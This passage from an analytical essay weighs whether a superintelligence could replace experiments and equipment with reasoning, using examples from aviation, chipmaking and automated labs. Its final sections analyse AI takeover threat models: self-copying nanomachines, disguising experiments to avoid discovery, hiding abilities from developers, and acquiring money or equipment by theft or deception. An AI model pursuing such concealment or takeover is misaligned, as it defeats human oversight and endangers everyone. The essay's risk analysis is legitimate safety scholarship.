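Anthropic also disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as *Fortune* reported in November 2026. That would pay for more than 6,000 training runs at $140 million each. At first sight, this strongly supports Kelly's argument, since a company with some of the world's best AIs still expects to need enormous amounts of equipment.

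But much of that equipment will serve customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, and every answer a customer pays for takes computing power. A company could have a perfect substitute for experiments and still need vast numbers of chips to sell its product. Readers can infer little about research from the total commitment unless the company also reveals how it will divide the chips between research and customers, which Anthropic has not done.

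The estimate for OpenAI is more informative because it covers only research and development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to publish audited figures for how they use all their compute. Their example, which uses illustrative numbers, assigns 64 percent to making AI more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. They roughly estimate that limiting the share used to make AI more capable to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If they are right, compute matters a good deal to AI research, but cutting most of it would only postpone an explosion.

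Even exact figures for research spending would not be enough to determine σ. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much a little more of that input would help now. For instance, if compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1 percent more compute should add about 0.67 percent to research effort. But a company could spend that share on compute whether thought is a good or a poor substitute for it.

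Changes in the shares are more revealing. In the CES model, spending on compute relative to spending on researchers is proportional to

(w/r)^(σ−1).

If compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 0.7, the company should buy about 25 times as much compute per researcher. The ratio of compute spending to salaries would then fall to a quarter. AI companies have not cut the ratio in this way. They have responded to cheaper compute by using much more of it, which is why Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was so high. Anyone who thinks σ is low has to explain the spending by saying that useful experiments have become larger and more expensive, as in their second estimate.

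Companies now face the same choice in their own data centers, because a chip can run either an experiment or an AI that plans experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently judged the extra AI labor more valuable than other research it could have done with that compute. But it did not say how large the share had become, and if the share started very small, most of the chips could still be running experiments.

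Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which an AI company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and sees which teams make the most progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but cheaper with AI ones. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, compute is not the bottleneck at present. But this result would apply only to a doubling, and an intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers by thousands.

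## Laboratories, factories and practical know-how

AI researchers work mainly with computer chips, which others have to manufacture. Most other technologies need many kinds of machines, and the cost varies enormously. The Wright brothers spent about $1,000 to develop and fly the first successful airplane in 1903, while a new plant for the most advanced chips costs over $20 billion.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

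The $1,000 figure is Orville Wright's recollection, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*, and it leaves out the time he and his brother Wilbur spent. Their best-funded rival, Samuel Langley, ran the Smithsonian Institution and received $50,000 from the US War Department. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* puts Langley's spending at $73,000, including Smithsonian money. His full-size airplane fell into the Potomac River on both attempts to fly it in late 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights flew.

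Langley paid for a much better engine than the Wrights had, with about 52 horsepower to their 12, but his frame was too weak. In Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, the flight historian Peter Jakab explains that Langley simply enlarged his small models. Making an airplane four times as large in every dimension multiplies its weight by 64 but the cross-section of each strut by only 16, so each strut bears four times the stress.

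The Wrights' calculations went wrong too. Their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected from the formula

L = k·S·V²·C,

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, and C depends on its shape and angle. They took C from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The constant k, Smeaton's coefficient, was almost 150 years old. Lift depends on the product of k and C, so measuring a glider's lift could not show which number was wrong. The brothers had doubts about both, and in a speech to engineers that September, Wilbur suggested that Lilienthal's tables contained errors.

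To find out, they built a wind tunnel, little more than a box with a fan. They cut and hammered model wings from strips of steel in their bicycle shop, then mounted each one on a balance that compared its lift with the air pressure on flat plates in the same wind. This made k cancel out, so the balance measured C directly. NASA estimates that they made between 100 and 200 models and studied about 30 in detail. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* counts 38 models tested in detail at 45 angles each, which would come to about 1,700 measurements. By mid-December the brothers knew that Lilienthal's tables were largely right and that Smeaton's coefficient was about 50 percent too high. They had also applied the tables to wings with different proportions from Lilienthal's, which accounted for some of the missing lift.

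Grinder and Cooper (2017) point out in *Winning Without Subsidies* that Langley spent 70 times as much as the Wrights and still failed. This is good evidence that skill can make up for a small budget, but poor evidence that thought can replace experiments, because the Wrights succeeded by running many cheap ones. They could test model wings quickly and safely. Without those tests, Wilbur would probably have kept blaming the wrong number. The Wrights' success is also a biased sample, since many other inventors with small budgets built airplanes that never flew.

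A modern computer can calculate much of what the Wrights measured. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. However, Boeing's engineers could check their software against decades of wind-tunnel results.

### Chip plants and extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmaking has no equivalent of the bicycle shop. In November 2026, plans became public for a possible Texas plant by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the cost. According to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026), TSMC is still considering the site, and construction would last from 2027 to 2031. In Arizona, TSMC has raised its planned investment from $12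 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, which would pay for more than six plants.

Experienced builders finish chip plants much faster. According to TechSpot, a plant typically takes about 38 months in the United States, from permits and design to first production, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20. The main reason is that Taiwanese companies have built so many. TSMC needed nearly five years for its first Arizona plant, partly because of labor problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, the company now expects to finish later ones in about two years because it has found reliable contractors and knows where delays arise. An AI that planned as well as an experienced builder might therefore save years on a first plant. It would save a smaller share of the money, since manufacturing equipment costs about the same in both countries.

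The machines that print the circuits are the hardest to make. These lithography machines project a pattern of light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, which turns them into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Nearly every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

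*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's website, traces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to the mid-1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan. ASML began work on it in 1997, and its head of technology once predicted mass production in 2006. The first product with chips made using EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's research spending at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

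Much of the delay came from the light source. In 2010 it produced one watt, according to ASML, and the company eventually needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If printing speed is proportional to the source's power, a one-watt source would print one wafer every two hours. An engineer who worked on the source recalls some early success and a hope that the problem would be easier than expected. The physical principle was sound, but the team had to make the source work reliably at full power.

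A better physicist might have avoided some dead ends. But chipmakers then spent years adapting the rest of their process, including the plates that hold the pattern, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and the software for designing chips. A change in one could require changes in the others, so they had to keep testing the whole process.

China's attempt to catch up is a test of how much it helps to know that a machine can work. Export restrictions prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines, but their engineers can learn from ASML's approach and have extensive state support. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) still suggests that forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV should start from the late 2030s. It notes that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that each machine contains more than 100,000 components.

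James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that a Chinese EUV prototype had not made any chips by August 2026. In October a Chinese startup demonstrated a 15-watt light source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, which is 15 times the power ASML had in 2010 but a small fraction of 250 watts. The slow progress shows that human engineers need more than published science and a generous budget to build an EUV machine quickly. A superintelligence might learn faster from each failed prototype, but it would still need suppliers able to make the parts.

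### Know-how that nobody has written down

One thing a newcomer to chipmaking lacks is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded with written instructions alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

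Sometimes even the experts don't know what makes a process work. The United States made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989, and had trouble when it tried to make more in the 2000s. Researchers solved the problem only after the new production line had made faulty material. They found that the original process had depended on an impurity, which modern purification was removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed this on.

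In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that almost every skill requires practice in the real world. On this view, AI became good at programming because the internet is full of computer programs, which are examples of the finished work. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, so even an AI that learned a hundred times more from each example would gain nothing, because there are no examples to learn from. Reed compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

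Reed doubts that simulated practice can replace real-world experience. An AI that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation rewards the right behavior, so it may get better at the simulation without getting better at the task. Some data also do not exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. Reed therefore expects AI to acquire most skills through slow and expensive work in the economy, even if AI research is fully automated.

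The argument works best for skills that depend on other people, such as selling or negotiating, and is weaker for physical skills. A robot that drops a box gets a clear signal within a second. The laws of mechanics also do not depend on anyone's preferences, which is why robots that practiced walking in a simulator can walk on real floors. Reed also calls the claim about missing data partly a guess.

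People can write down more know-how than they usually do. Google DeepMind describes "skills", which are often plain text files that tell an AI agent how to perform a task. One of the company's biologists has turned parts of her research process into such files, although she says agents are not yet fully reliable. Laboratories can also let agents read their old notebooks. For manual work, developers record people operating robots by remote control and train AI on the recordings. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

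Neither text nor video will capture something that nobody noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. A sensor could record it, but only if someone thought to measure it. Still, AI has a big advantage over human apprentices. Once one robot has learned to do a weld, its developer can copy the skill to a million others, whereas every human welder has to be trained. Practice is still necessary, but the amount needed per robot could become very small.

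### Renting equipment

An inventor who needs a $20 billion plant can pay to use someone else's. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, pays TSMC to manufacture them, as do hundreds of smaller companies. Biologists also send designs to contract laboratories. At a cloud laboratory, customers program their experiments over the internet, and robots and technicians carry them out. In 2021 Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would build one for $40 million.

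Renting turns a large purchase into a fee. If a laboratory costs C to build, charges customers a fee f per experiment, and costs v per experiment to run, owning it becomes cheaper after

C / (f − v)

experiments. With a cost of $40 million, a fee of $5,000 and running costs of $1,000, that is 10,000 experiments. Someone who needs only 50 can pay $250,000 instead of $40 million.

Renters have to wait their turn, though. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from order to result is

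T = s / (1 − u).

Here s is the average time a job takes, excluding the wait, and u is the share of the time that the equipment is busy. If the equipment is busy half the time, a one-day job takes two days on average, including the wait. At 90 percent it takes ten days, and at 95 percent it takes twenty. Google DeepMind reports that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at shared facilities. A customer with a lot of money can pay to go first.

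The owner also decides which jobs to accept. Public facilities often select from written proposals, a process that can take months. Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. A contractor may also make mistakes that the customer cannot see, raise its prices or go out of business, and these risks add up when an inventor uses several contractors in sequence.

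### Investment in automated laboratories

Several companies with AI expertise have decided to build their own laboratories. Lila Sciences, which uses AI to direct experiments in biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Periodic Labs started in September 2025 with $300 million, and one of its first goals is to find better superconductors. Google DeepMind has a biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and in December 2025 announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026.

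Governments are also paying for laboratory automation. Google DeepMind cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of automated laboratories, and a British materials center that cost £81 million. DeepMind expects the full cost of automating laboratories to be more than any single institution can afford.

The results so far fall well short of the ambitions. GPT-5 lowered the cost of producing protein in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, but that is far from a scientific revolution, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind judged automated laboratories to be still at an early stage. The sums that Lila and Periodic raised reflect investors' hopes, since neither company had a record of major discoveries at the time.

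These investments are still informative, because the buyers know both AI and science. Periodic's founders are Liam Fedus, a former research leader at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led work on GNoME, DeepMind's materials model. They would have had little reason to buy furnaces and X-ray machines if they thought a better AI could learn enough from existing data, so their choice suggests that they consider new experimental data scarcer than capable models.

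Companies that build laboratories also have commercial reasons to emphasize the need for them. A laboratory produces data that competitors cannot download, so it is a good investment even if a much smarter AI could eventually do without the data. Someone raising $300 million for a laboratory will naturally tell investors that laboratories are the bottleneck. These companies are also planning for the AI of the next few years, so their spending is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would need.

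### GNoME's predictions and the A-Lab

When DeepMind announced GNoME's 380,000 predicted materials in November 2023, it said that laboratories elsewhere had made 736 of them, or about 0.2 percent, without following the predictions. These matches are therefore good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but they are much weaker evidence about the other 99.8 percent, most of which nobody had tried to make.

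In 2024 two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample of the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. A material for a battery or solar cell must also be more than stable, because it needs particular properties and a factory must be able to produce it cheaply.

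The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to speed up the next step. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and take X-ray measurements of the product, which software uses to identify the compound. The team chose targets using calculations from a public materials database and from DeepMind. They reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

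In March 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues published a reanalysis of the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes it had probably made a known compound. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the real samples two elements probably shared positions at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyze the measurements better, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

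If the critics are right, the robots worked well and the weak points were the predictions and the interpretation of the results. A more capable AI could improve both, so this episode fits Kelly's view less well than it first appears. But better analysis would not always be enough. Two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost identically, so a laboratory may need a different measurement, such as one using a beam of neutrons, to tell how they are arranged.

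### How fast robots and factories could multiply

So far, building equipment has required people. If AI could direct robots that build factories and more robots, capital could reproduce itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, analyzes this possibility and describes three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems tell human workers what to do, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This would get around the shortage of robots, since people already have skilled hands. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and AI that can do all cognitive work, the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, which they think might eventually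 copy themselves in days or weeks. They base that estimate on how production costs have fallen in the past and on how quickly living things reproduce. This stage is by far the most speculative, because no such machines exist.

Binder reaches a similar figure for robots by a different route. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, with an error of only a couple of percentage points. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the simplest version of the calculation is

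x = A·x + g·B·x.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, A·x is everything the industries use up in production, including replacements for worn-out machines, and B·x is the equipment and buildings they need. The remaining output goes into expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy could sustain. At a growth rate of g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

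Binder applies the method to 402 industries, using the tables for 2017 and assuming that robots do all the work.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | about 1 year | today's physical technology, AI does all cognitive work |
| Binder, basic case | about 1 year | 2017 production methods, nearly all output reinvested |
| Binder, with construction delays | well under 2 years | as in the basic case |
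| Binder, more consumption | 20 months | half of output reinvested |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 | solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs |

The present economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit, and they could be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it runs around the clock.

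These estimates are for an economy that already has its robots. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. The calculation also assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their hands. Binder argues that the hardware is good enough, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades.

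Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Workers from the other 19 could move to the remaining task, so output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But this assumes that former accountants and truck drivers can learn the task quickly. The remaining work might include keeping an EUV light source running, which only a few people know how to do, and training more takes years.

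Chip plants are the hardest case for yearly doubling. If demand doubles every year and a plant takes 38 months to build, demand will grow ninefold during construction, so builders have to start work on plants for nine times today's output. At the Taiwanese pace of 20 months, the figure is about three times. This is expensive but possible, and Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would barely slow growth. The supply of chipmaking machines may be a tighter limit. In 2022 ASML wanted to increase production of EUV machines from 40 a year to about 60. That pace would double output in 1.7 years, and Hofman reports that ASML's suppliers were struggling to keep up.

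Robots and factories should also improve with experience. According to Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots followed a similar pattern, each doubling of the robot population would take less time than the last.

Greater intelligence would help here, but perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose human engineers could reduce the doubling time to one month after building 100 billion robots. A superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach the same point after 10 billion, about 3.3 doublings sooner (2^3.3 ≈ 10). Each later doubling would bring the same improvement as before, so this would be a one-time gain unless the AI also found a better way to learn or a quite different kind of machine.

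An AI that starts with a tenth as much capital needs 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, which takes about 3.3 years if capital doubles annually. Starting with $1 million of equipment, it would pass $1 trillion after 20 doublings. But Binder's growth rate is for an economy with all 402 industries, including the ones that make its chips. An AI with a million-dollar workshop would have almost none of these industries, and would have to keep buying chips, motors and steel from companies that people own.

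## What the dispute implies for an AI takeover with little money

A misaligned AI could avoid building its own industry if it could design one decisive device and have people make the parts.

### The low-capital argument

The argument has three premises:

- **Design:** a superintelligence could design a technology powerful enough to defeat everyone who might resist it.
- **Testing:** the design would work with little or no testing.
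- **Manufacture:** existing companies could make the parts cheaply, without knowing what they were for.

If all three are true, the plan costs a few orders and a helper's fee, and lack of money would hardly matter.

The standard example comes from a June 2022 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, an AI with internet access designs microscopic machinery and orders the components from commercial suppliers. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to put them together. The result is a tiny factory that builds better machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better.

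The scenario of an AI taking over with little money resembles the one Kelly mocked in 2008. A reader's comment on titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) quotes another early version, in which the AI takes the fastest route to power "rather than bothering with the digital counters that humans call money". People use money to get others to make and move things, so an AI with machines that could build anything from raw materials would have little use for it.

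### Thirty years of trial and error

Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to the essay, divides the scenario into steps. The AI has to design the first factory, adapt the design to what suppliers can make, design the machines that the factory will build, and carry out the attack. Sokolsky points out that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the AI can do all this without the trial and error that human inventors need.

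Sokolsky uses past inventions to estimate how long trial and error takes. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but by then people had been building airplanes for decades. Technologies with little earlier work behind them took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working airplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to one that could sink a warship. Sokolsky concludes that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people, because until then people would have to do its experiments.

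This estimate is probably too long. As one of Sokolsky's commenters argues, the count should start when people begin working seriously on a problem, and few people worked on submarines for most of those 63 years. Sokolsky also counts 40 years from Einstein's relativity to the atomic bomb, but chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. (The American project cost about $2 billion, so it isn't an example of invention without capital.) Several of Sokolsky's periods also end with mass production. If a machine can copy itself, its inventor needs to build only one, so the Wrights' first four years are a fairer comparison than the full 27.

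Sokolsky's point that an AI would depend on people is stronger. Its computers need electricity and spare parts, and even a pencil depends on the work of millions of people. An AI that wanted to survive would have to replace those workers before attacking them, and it could not do this just by breaking into factories' computers. Sokolsky quotes the commenter anonymousaisafety, who explains that even highly automated factories make only a particular set of products. People load the materials, move parts between production lines and physically alter the machines when the product changes. A new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right equipment.

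Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem because the self-copying machines both defeat humanity and replace human industry. The AI therefore has to get much more right than if it needed only a weapon.

### Time, mistakes and discovery

titotal doubts that an AI could calculate its way through the scenario, for the same reasons that make exact simulation so expensive, and identifies three costs of having to run experiments instead.

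The most obvious consequence is delay. A plan that would take days or weeks if everything worked could take years. If the first components fail to form a factory, the AI has to find out why. It may need a laboratory, which means finding a building, hiring staff and inventing a cover story.

An AI that relies on approximations will also make mistakes, some of which it cannot undo. For example, machines released around the world might activate early because of conditions the AI had not foreseen, which would give people time to respond.

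titotal considers discovery the most important cost, because every experiment gives someone a chance to notice the plan. People could respond by shutting down data centers or even the electricity supply, which humans can live without and an AI cannot. The planning itself might attract attention. If an AI secretly spent half its computing power on designing machinery, it would be slower at its official work than a rival model. Its developers might replace it, or investigate and discover the plot.

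In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal describes an attempt to develop this kind of technology. In the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a factory that could assemble objects from individual atoms, and hoped to have commercial versions by 2030. Its theorists simulated tools for placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The only experimental team to join, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the surface in atomic detail, so the team could not have checked whether an atom had landed in the right place. The simulations had no practical use without better imaging.

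A superintelligence might have avoided some of this wasted effort. titotal says that theorists easily miss such problems, but specialists in imaging could have foreseen this one, and an AI could have read everything they had published. It would still have needed a way to see the atoms, or a design that didn't require seeing them. titotal guesses that machines of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all. If an AI tried to develop them, titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it, if they looked.

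titotal also puts the chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's scenario is impossible to calculate in practice at over 99 percent. This is an informal guess, and it sets a strict standard, because the last steps require a weapon that kills practically everyone within the first few attempts. An AI could take control without achieving that. titotal accepts that mistakes at one of the steps would do the AI little harm, and that other plans might be easier to calculate.

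### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so all the numbers here are invented. Suppose a plan has five untested steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

To have a 90 percent chance overall, the AI would need each step to be about 98 percent reliable.

Now suppose the AI runs 50 experiments, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan. If these chances are independent, the probability that someone notices at least once is

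1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

The result depends heavily on how well the AI can disguise each experiment.

| Number of experiments | Noticed, at 0.1% each | Noticed, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |

The AI therefore has to weigh the risk of failure against the risk of discovery. Suppose that ten experiments on each step would raise its reliability from 80 to 98 percent. After 50 experiments, the plan would have a 90 percent chance of working but only a 36 percent chance of still being secret. The chance of both is 33 percent, the same as with no testing at all. If the AI could cut the risk of exposure to 0.5 percent per experiment, the chance of both would rise to 70 percent. An AI that hides its experiments well can run more of them at the same overall risk of discovery, so deception can partly make up for imperfect foresight.

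Real steps and experiments are unlikely to be independent. All five steps might rely on the same understanding of physics, for example. In the extreme case, they would all work or all fail together, and the plan would have an 80 percent chance of success instead of 33 percent. At the opposite extreme, no two steps would ever fail together. The five 20 percent chances of failure would then add up to 100 percent, so the plan could never work.

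If the same supplier handles every order with the same checks, an order that passes once will probably pass again. In the extreme case, the chance of being noticed stays at 2 percent however many orders the AI places. But suspicion can build up. A supplier who ignores one odd order may start to wonder at the tenth, and an investigator who discovers one experiment can search the records for the others.

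Both calculations also assume that a single failure ends the plan. An AI that could try two independent designs at each step would have a 96 percent chance of getting each step right, and an 82 percent chance of completing all five. People who notice an experiment also may not stop the plan, since a supplier might cancel the order and tell nobody.

### How a superintelligence might need less testing

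Some of Yudkowsky's defenders accept that the AI would need experiments, but expect them to be quick and cheap. One commenter on *Contra EY* agrees that a major new technology takes a lot of trial and error, but doubts that an AI would be as slow at it as people are. The methods Yudkowsky and Soares list for shortening tests would help. Defenders who reply this way give up the claim that an AI would need no experiments, and defend the more modest claims that it would need fewer, or cheaper and faster ones.

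The cost of experiments may not be a serious obstacle. Renting a laboratory for 50 experiments would cost far less than building one, and a capable AI could plausibly earn or borrow the money. The time experiments take and the risk of being discovered are harder to reduce. An AI could lower the risk of discovery by making its experiments look ordinary, but it would still have to run them rather than rely on reasoning alone.

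A stronger reply is that the AI can choose a design whose behavior is easy to calculate. One of Sokolsky's commenters suggests using many simple parts instead of a few complicated ones, which would make the machine clumsier but predictions of its behavior more accurate. This would substitute thought for testing. But nobody has shown that a predictable design exists for a machine that can build other machines, copy itself and survive outdoors. A design with more parts also has more connections that could fail.

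Another defender imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers, with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They may use 10³⁰ computer operations for simulations but can run practically no new experiments. Many people feel that this group could design the tiny factory. That intuition may be right if existing data and known physics are enough to find a working design. But if the design depends on a fact that nobody has measured and that the permitted simulations cannot supply, the extra years will not help.

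### Whether refuting the example matters

Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a lower bound, so some defenders think objections to its details miss the point. Readers of titotal's post argued about this using a story about a ship. Alice keeps warning that the ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert finds the boilers safe, Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The reader who told the story thought everyone should now trust Alice's prediction somewhat less. Another answered that the real prediction was sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one way a saboteur might sink a ship.

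The first reader replied that if someone picked the ten most convincing methods of sabotage and none of them worked, confidence in the saboteur ought to fall. Refuting one method should therefore lower it a little. This seems right. Also, if the tiny factory is impossible or would take decades to develop, the scenario does not establish a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. titotal claimed only to have examined one proposed method, not to have disproved AI risk as a whole.

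Yudkowsky's defenders can appeal to a rule that Yudkowsky explained to Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The probability that two things both happen is never higher than the probability that one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A detailed scenario can't be more probable than a general one that includes it, but people often get this wrong because details make a story more vivid. In an experiment at a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete break in diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the break in relations alone. By the same rule, a superintelligence is at least as likely to have some way to take over as it is to succeed with tiny self-copying machines.

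But "with little money" and "with little testing" are also details. A takeover of any kind is at least as likely as a cheap takeover with no experiments. Someone who defends the general danger by setting aside the example's details therefore also gives up some of the support for the low-capital argument.

### Taking over with other people's capital

Other replies explain how an AI could take over even if thought were a poor substitute for experiments and equipment. These replies may be good reasons to worry about AI, but they are not evidence for the testing premise.

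An AI may already have access to expensive equipment. It runs on its developer's computers, and some developers connect their models to laboratories, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. A misaligned AI could learn a great deal there just by doing its job. It would need to hide only what it intended to do with the results, not the experiments themselves, so the 2 percent risk in the illustration might fall close to zero. The work would still use as much capital as before, even if the AI had no money of its own.

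An AI could also start poor and become rich. In another online debate, a defender of fast takeover expects a superintelligence to earn or steal large sums within days or weeks, break into computers around the world, and get people to work for it by hiring, tricking or threatening them. The critic in that debate replies that an AI still depends on power plants, which would fail soon after their staff disappeared. The defender imagines that a single AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could collect chips and panels from empty buildings and slowly rebuild industry. Neither has tested how long such a system would last. In both scenarios, the AI gets its capital from people, by acquiring their money in the first and salvaging their equipment in the second.

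The AI could also choose a plan that needs little new science. Sokolsky's example is an AI that does not care whether it survives and tricks a government into launching its nuclear weapons. Sokolsky finds this less worrying than it sounds, because people could already do this without an AI. A commenter answers that an AI might be much better at it, and that most people who could try would rather stay alive. The commenter has a point, but such a plan relies on weapons that governments spent decades and enormous sums developing.

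Another commenter expects an AI to combine many uncertain attacks instead of relying on one perfect weapon. A reply in the same discussion points out that this differs from Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky described one hidden attack with a very high chance of success. If an AI used many weaker attacks, people might notice the first and respond before the rest.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

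Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's essay with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano thinks events could unfold much as Yudkowsky describes if someone were magically given an extraordinarily powerful misaligned AI, but he expects companies to develop less powerful AIs first. He thinks that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

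Christiano thinks an AI that hid its abilities would tend to lose out in training to one that showed them, because developers keep training AIs to do impressive things. People would therefore see AIs do only slightly less impressive things before any AI could develop nanotechnology. If he is right, a takeover would probably not come as a surprise, as it does in Yudkowsky's scenario. People would have some warning and their own capable AIs to help defend them.

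Those AIs would also have changed the world in ways that make a takeover easier. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently take power and people have little opportunity to resist. He guesses that AI might go from only doing research to controlling robots everywhere in less than a year. The transition is much slower in Binder's model, where total output takes several years to double, though an AI might not need to double the whole economy to win. In Christiano's version, the AI needs little money because people have already built the robots and given AI control of them for their own reasons.

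### Arguments since the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the technologies in one chapter as speculative in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website. They think exactly what a superintelligence would invent is harder to predict than that its technology would end up close to physical limits.

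This distinction is reasonable, but it supports the design premise much more than the testing premise. An AI might reach the limits of physics after a thousand experiments or after a million. Where technology will end up is weak evidence about how much equipment the AI would need along the way, and a takeover with little money depends on the early stages. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published a review of the book that lists three questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. One is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

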